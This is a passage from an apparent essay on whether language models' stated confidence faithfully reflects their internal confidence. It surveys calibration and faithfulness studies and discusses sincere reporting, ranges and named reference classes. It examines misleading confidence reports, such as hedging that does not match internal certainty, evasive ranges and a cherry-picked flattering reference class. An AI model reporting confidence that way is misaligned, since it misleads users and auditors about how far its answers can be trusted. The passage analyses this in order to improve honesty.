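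Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own certainty, and these improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Methods for improving ordinary calibration sometimes reduced faithfulness. On one set of questions, two such methods lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The two goals conflict when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the model should sound certain if faithfulness is judged by consistency but should express doubt to be calibrated.

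These scores depend on how people understand phrases such as "perhaps". If a model used "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, users might learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this consistency in 13 models. They calculated the model's average sampling confidence for each phrase, then used it to predict the model's confidence when the phrase appeared again. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on similar questions but 0.26 on other question sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its phrases all corresponded to similar confidence, so they did little to distinguish doubtful answers from firm ones.

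Hesitant language can also appear without a matching drop in internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long written reasoning. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but the confidence estimate from token probabilities rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The new version had learned to write with more self-questioning, which a reader could easily mistake for a candid admission of doubt.

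Training can directly target the match between a model's stated confidence and the agreement among its answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trains models to add hedges that reflect how much their answers vary, without changing the answers they tend to give. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for stating numbers close to the agreement among its samples, and for judging how well it has done so. The paper reports better faithfulness than earlier methods on a wide range of tasks. If such training works, "0.9" means that about 90% of the model's answers would agree. This is a fact about the model, so the report can be true even when the answer is wrong.

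### Sincerity without a true probability

A sceptic could object to this search for a matching state. Dawid denies that individuals have true risks, and Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a prediction method. If nothing in the world makes 0.9 the right probability for a particular answer, there seems to be nothing for the report to be honest about.

The best reply is that sincerity requires a definite state in the speaker but doesn't require a true probability in the world. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and would bet accordingly, but announces 30% so that a fair will go ahead. The forecaster is lying, whether or not the day has a true chance of rain. Dawid can agree, since he regards probabilities as personal.

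This answers the sceptic for people, but it leaves open whether a language model has such a state. The state needn't be perfectly precise. Few people could say whether their credence in rain is 0.70 or 0.72, but they can still lie about it by saying 0.3.

We can treat the altered report the same way. Suppose we put every plausible measure of the model's confidence on a common scale, and they all give between 0.85 and 0.95 for that question. A report of 0.6 is then false by all of them. If they range from 0.5 to 0.9, we have no good basis for calling 0.6 false. A single report can therefore be clearly unfaithful even if the model has no exact credence, but many reports will be borderline. This approach also depends on the questions we use to set the common scale.

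### Ranges and named classes

If a model's credence is imprecise, a range may be more honest than a single number. But "between 0.6 and 0.9" can mean several things. It could describe the spread of the model's internal measures, which is honest if they vary that much. It could be a confidence interval for a frequency. For example, if 90 of 100 similar answers were correct, a standard 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. It could also be a guaranteed range for this answer's own probability, but that would conflict with Barber's result that such ranges usually have to be very wide.

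*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents confidence as a *beta distribution* rather than a single number. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10), for example, both have an average of 0.9. After one wrong answer, the first average falls to 0.82 and the second only to 0.89, so the second represents much firmer confidence. The paper calls a distribution faithful if the outcome is not very surprising under it. A sincere report can therefore be unfaithful just because the answer turns out to be wrong, so faithfulness in this sense isn't a test of honesty.

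Ranges also make it easy to be evasive. A report of "between 0 and 1" would always be consistent with the model's credence, but it would be useless. Someone with a firm credence of 0.9 who says "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9" misleads the listener, even though the range includes 0.9.

A report that names its class is easier to check. Instead of "90%", a service could display: "In our March test of 2,000 questions about medicines, 90% of the answers with an original score of 0.9 were correct. This answer has an original score of 0.9." Both sentences are true or false whether or not the model has beliefs. If the service kept its original scores, an auditor could detect an altered report by looking up one entry, without knowing whether the medicines interact.

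For a single report of confidence to be honest, the class of questions behind it has to be specific enough. The service should state which questions it used, how it obtained the score and what information the model had, such as whether it could search a database. It should also fix the class before it sees the answer, so that it can't search for a flattering one.

Even an accurate report of confidence can be dishonest. Suppose a service reports that 90% of its answers about medicines at a given confidence score were correct, but knows that the figure for answers about drug interactions was only 70%. A user who asked about an interaction would have good reason to feel deceived. An honest service would also report the 70% and the number of answers it is based on.
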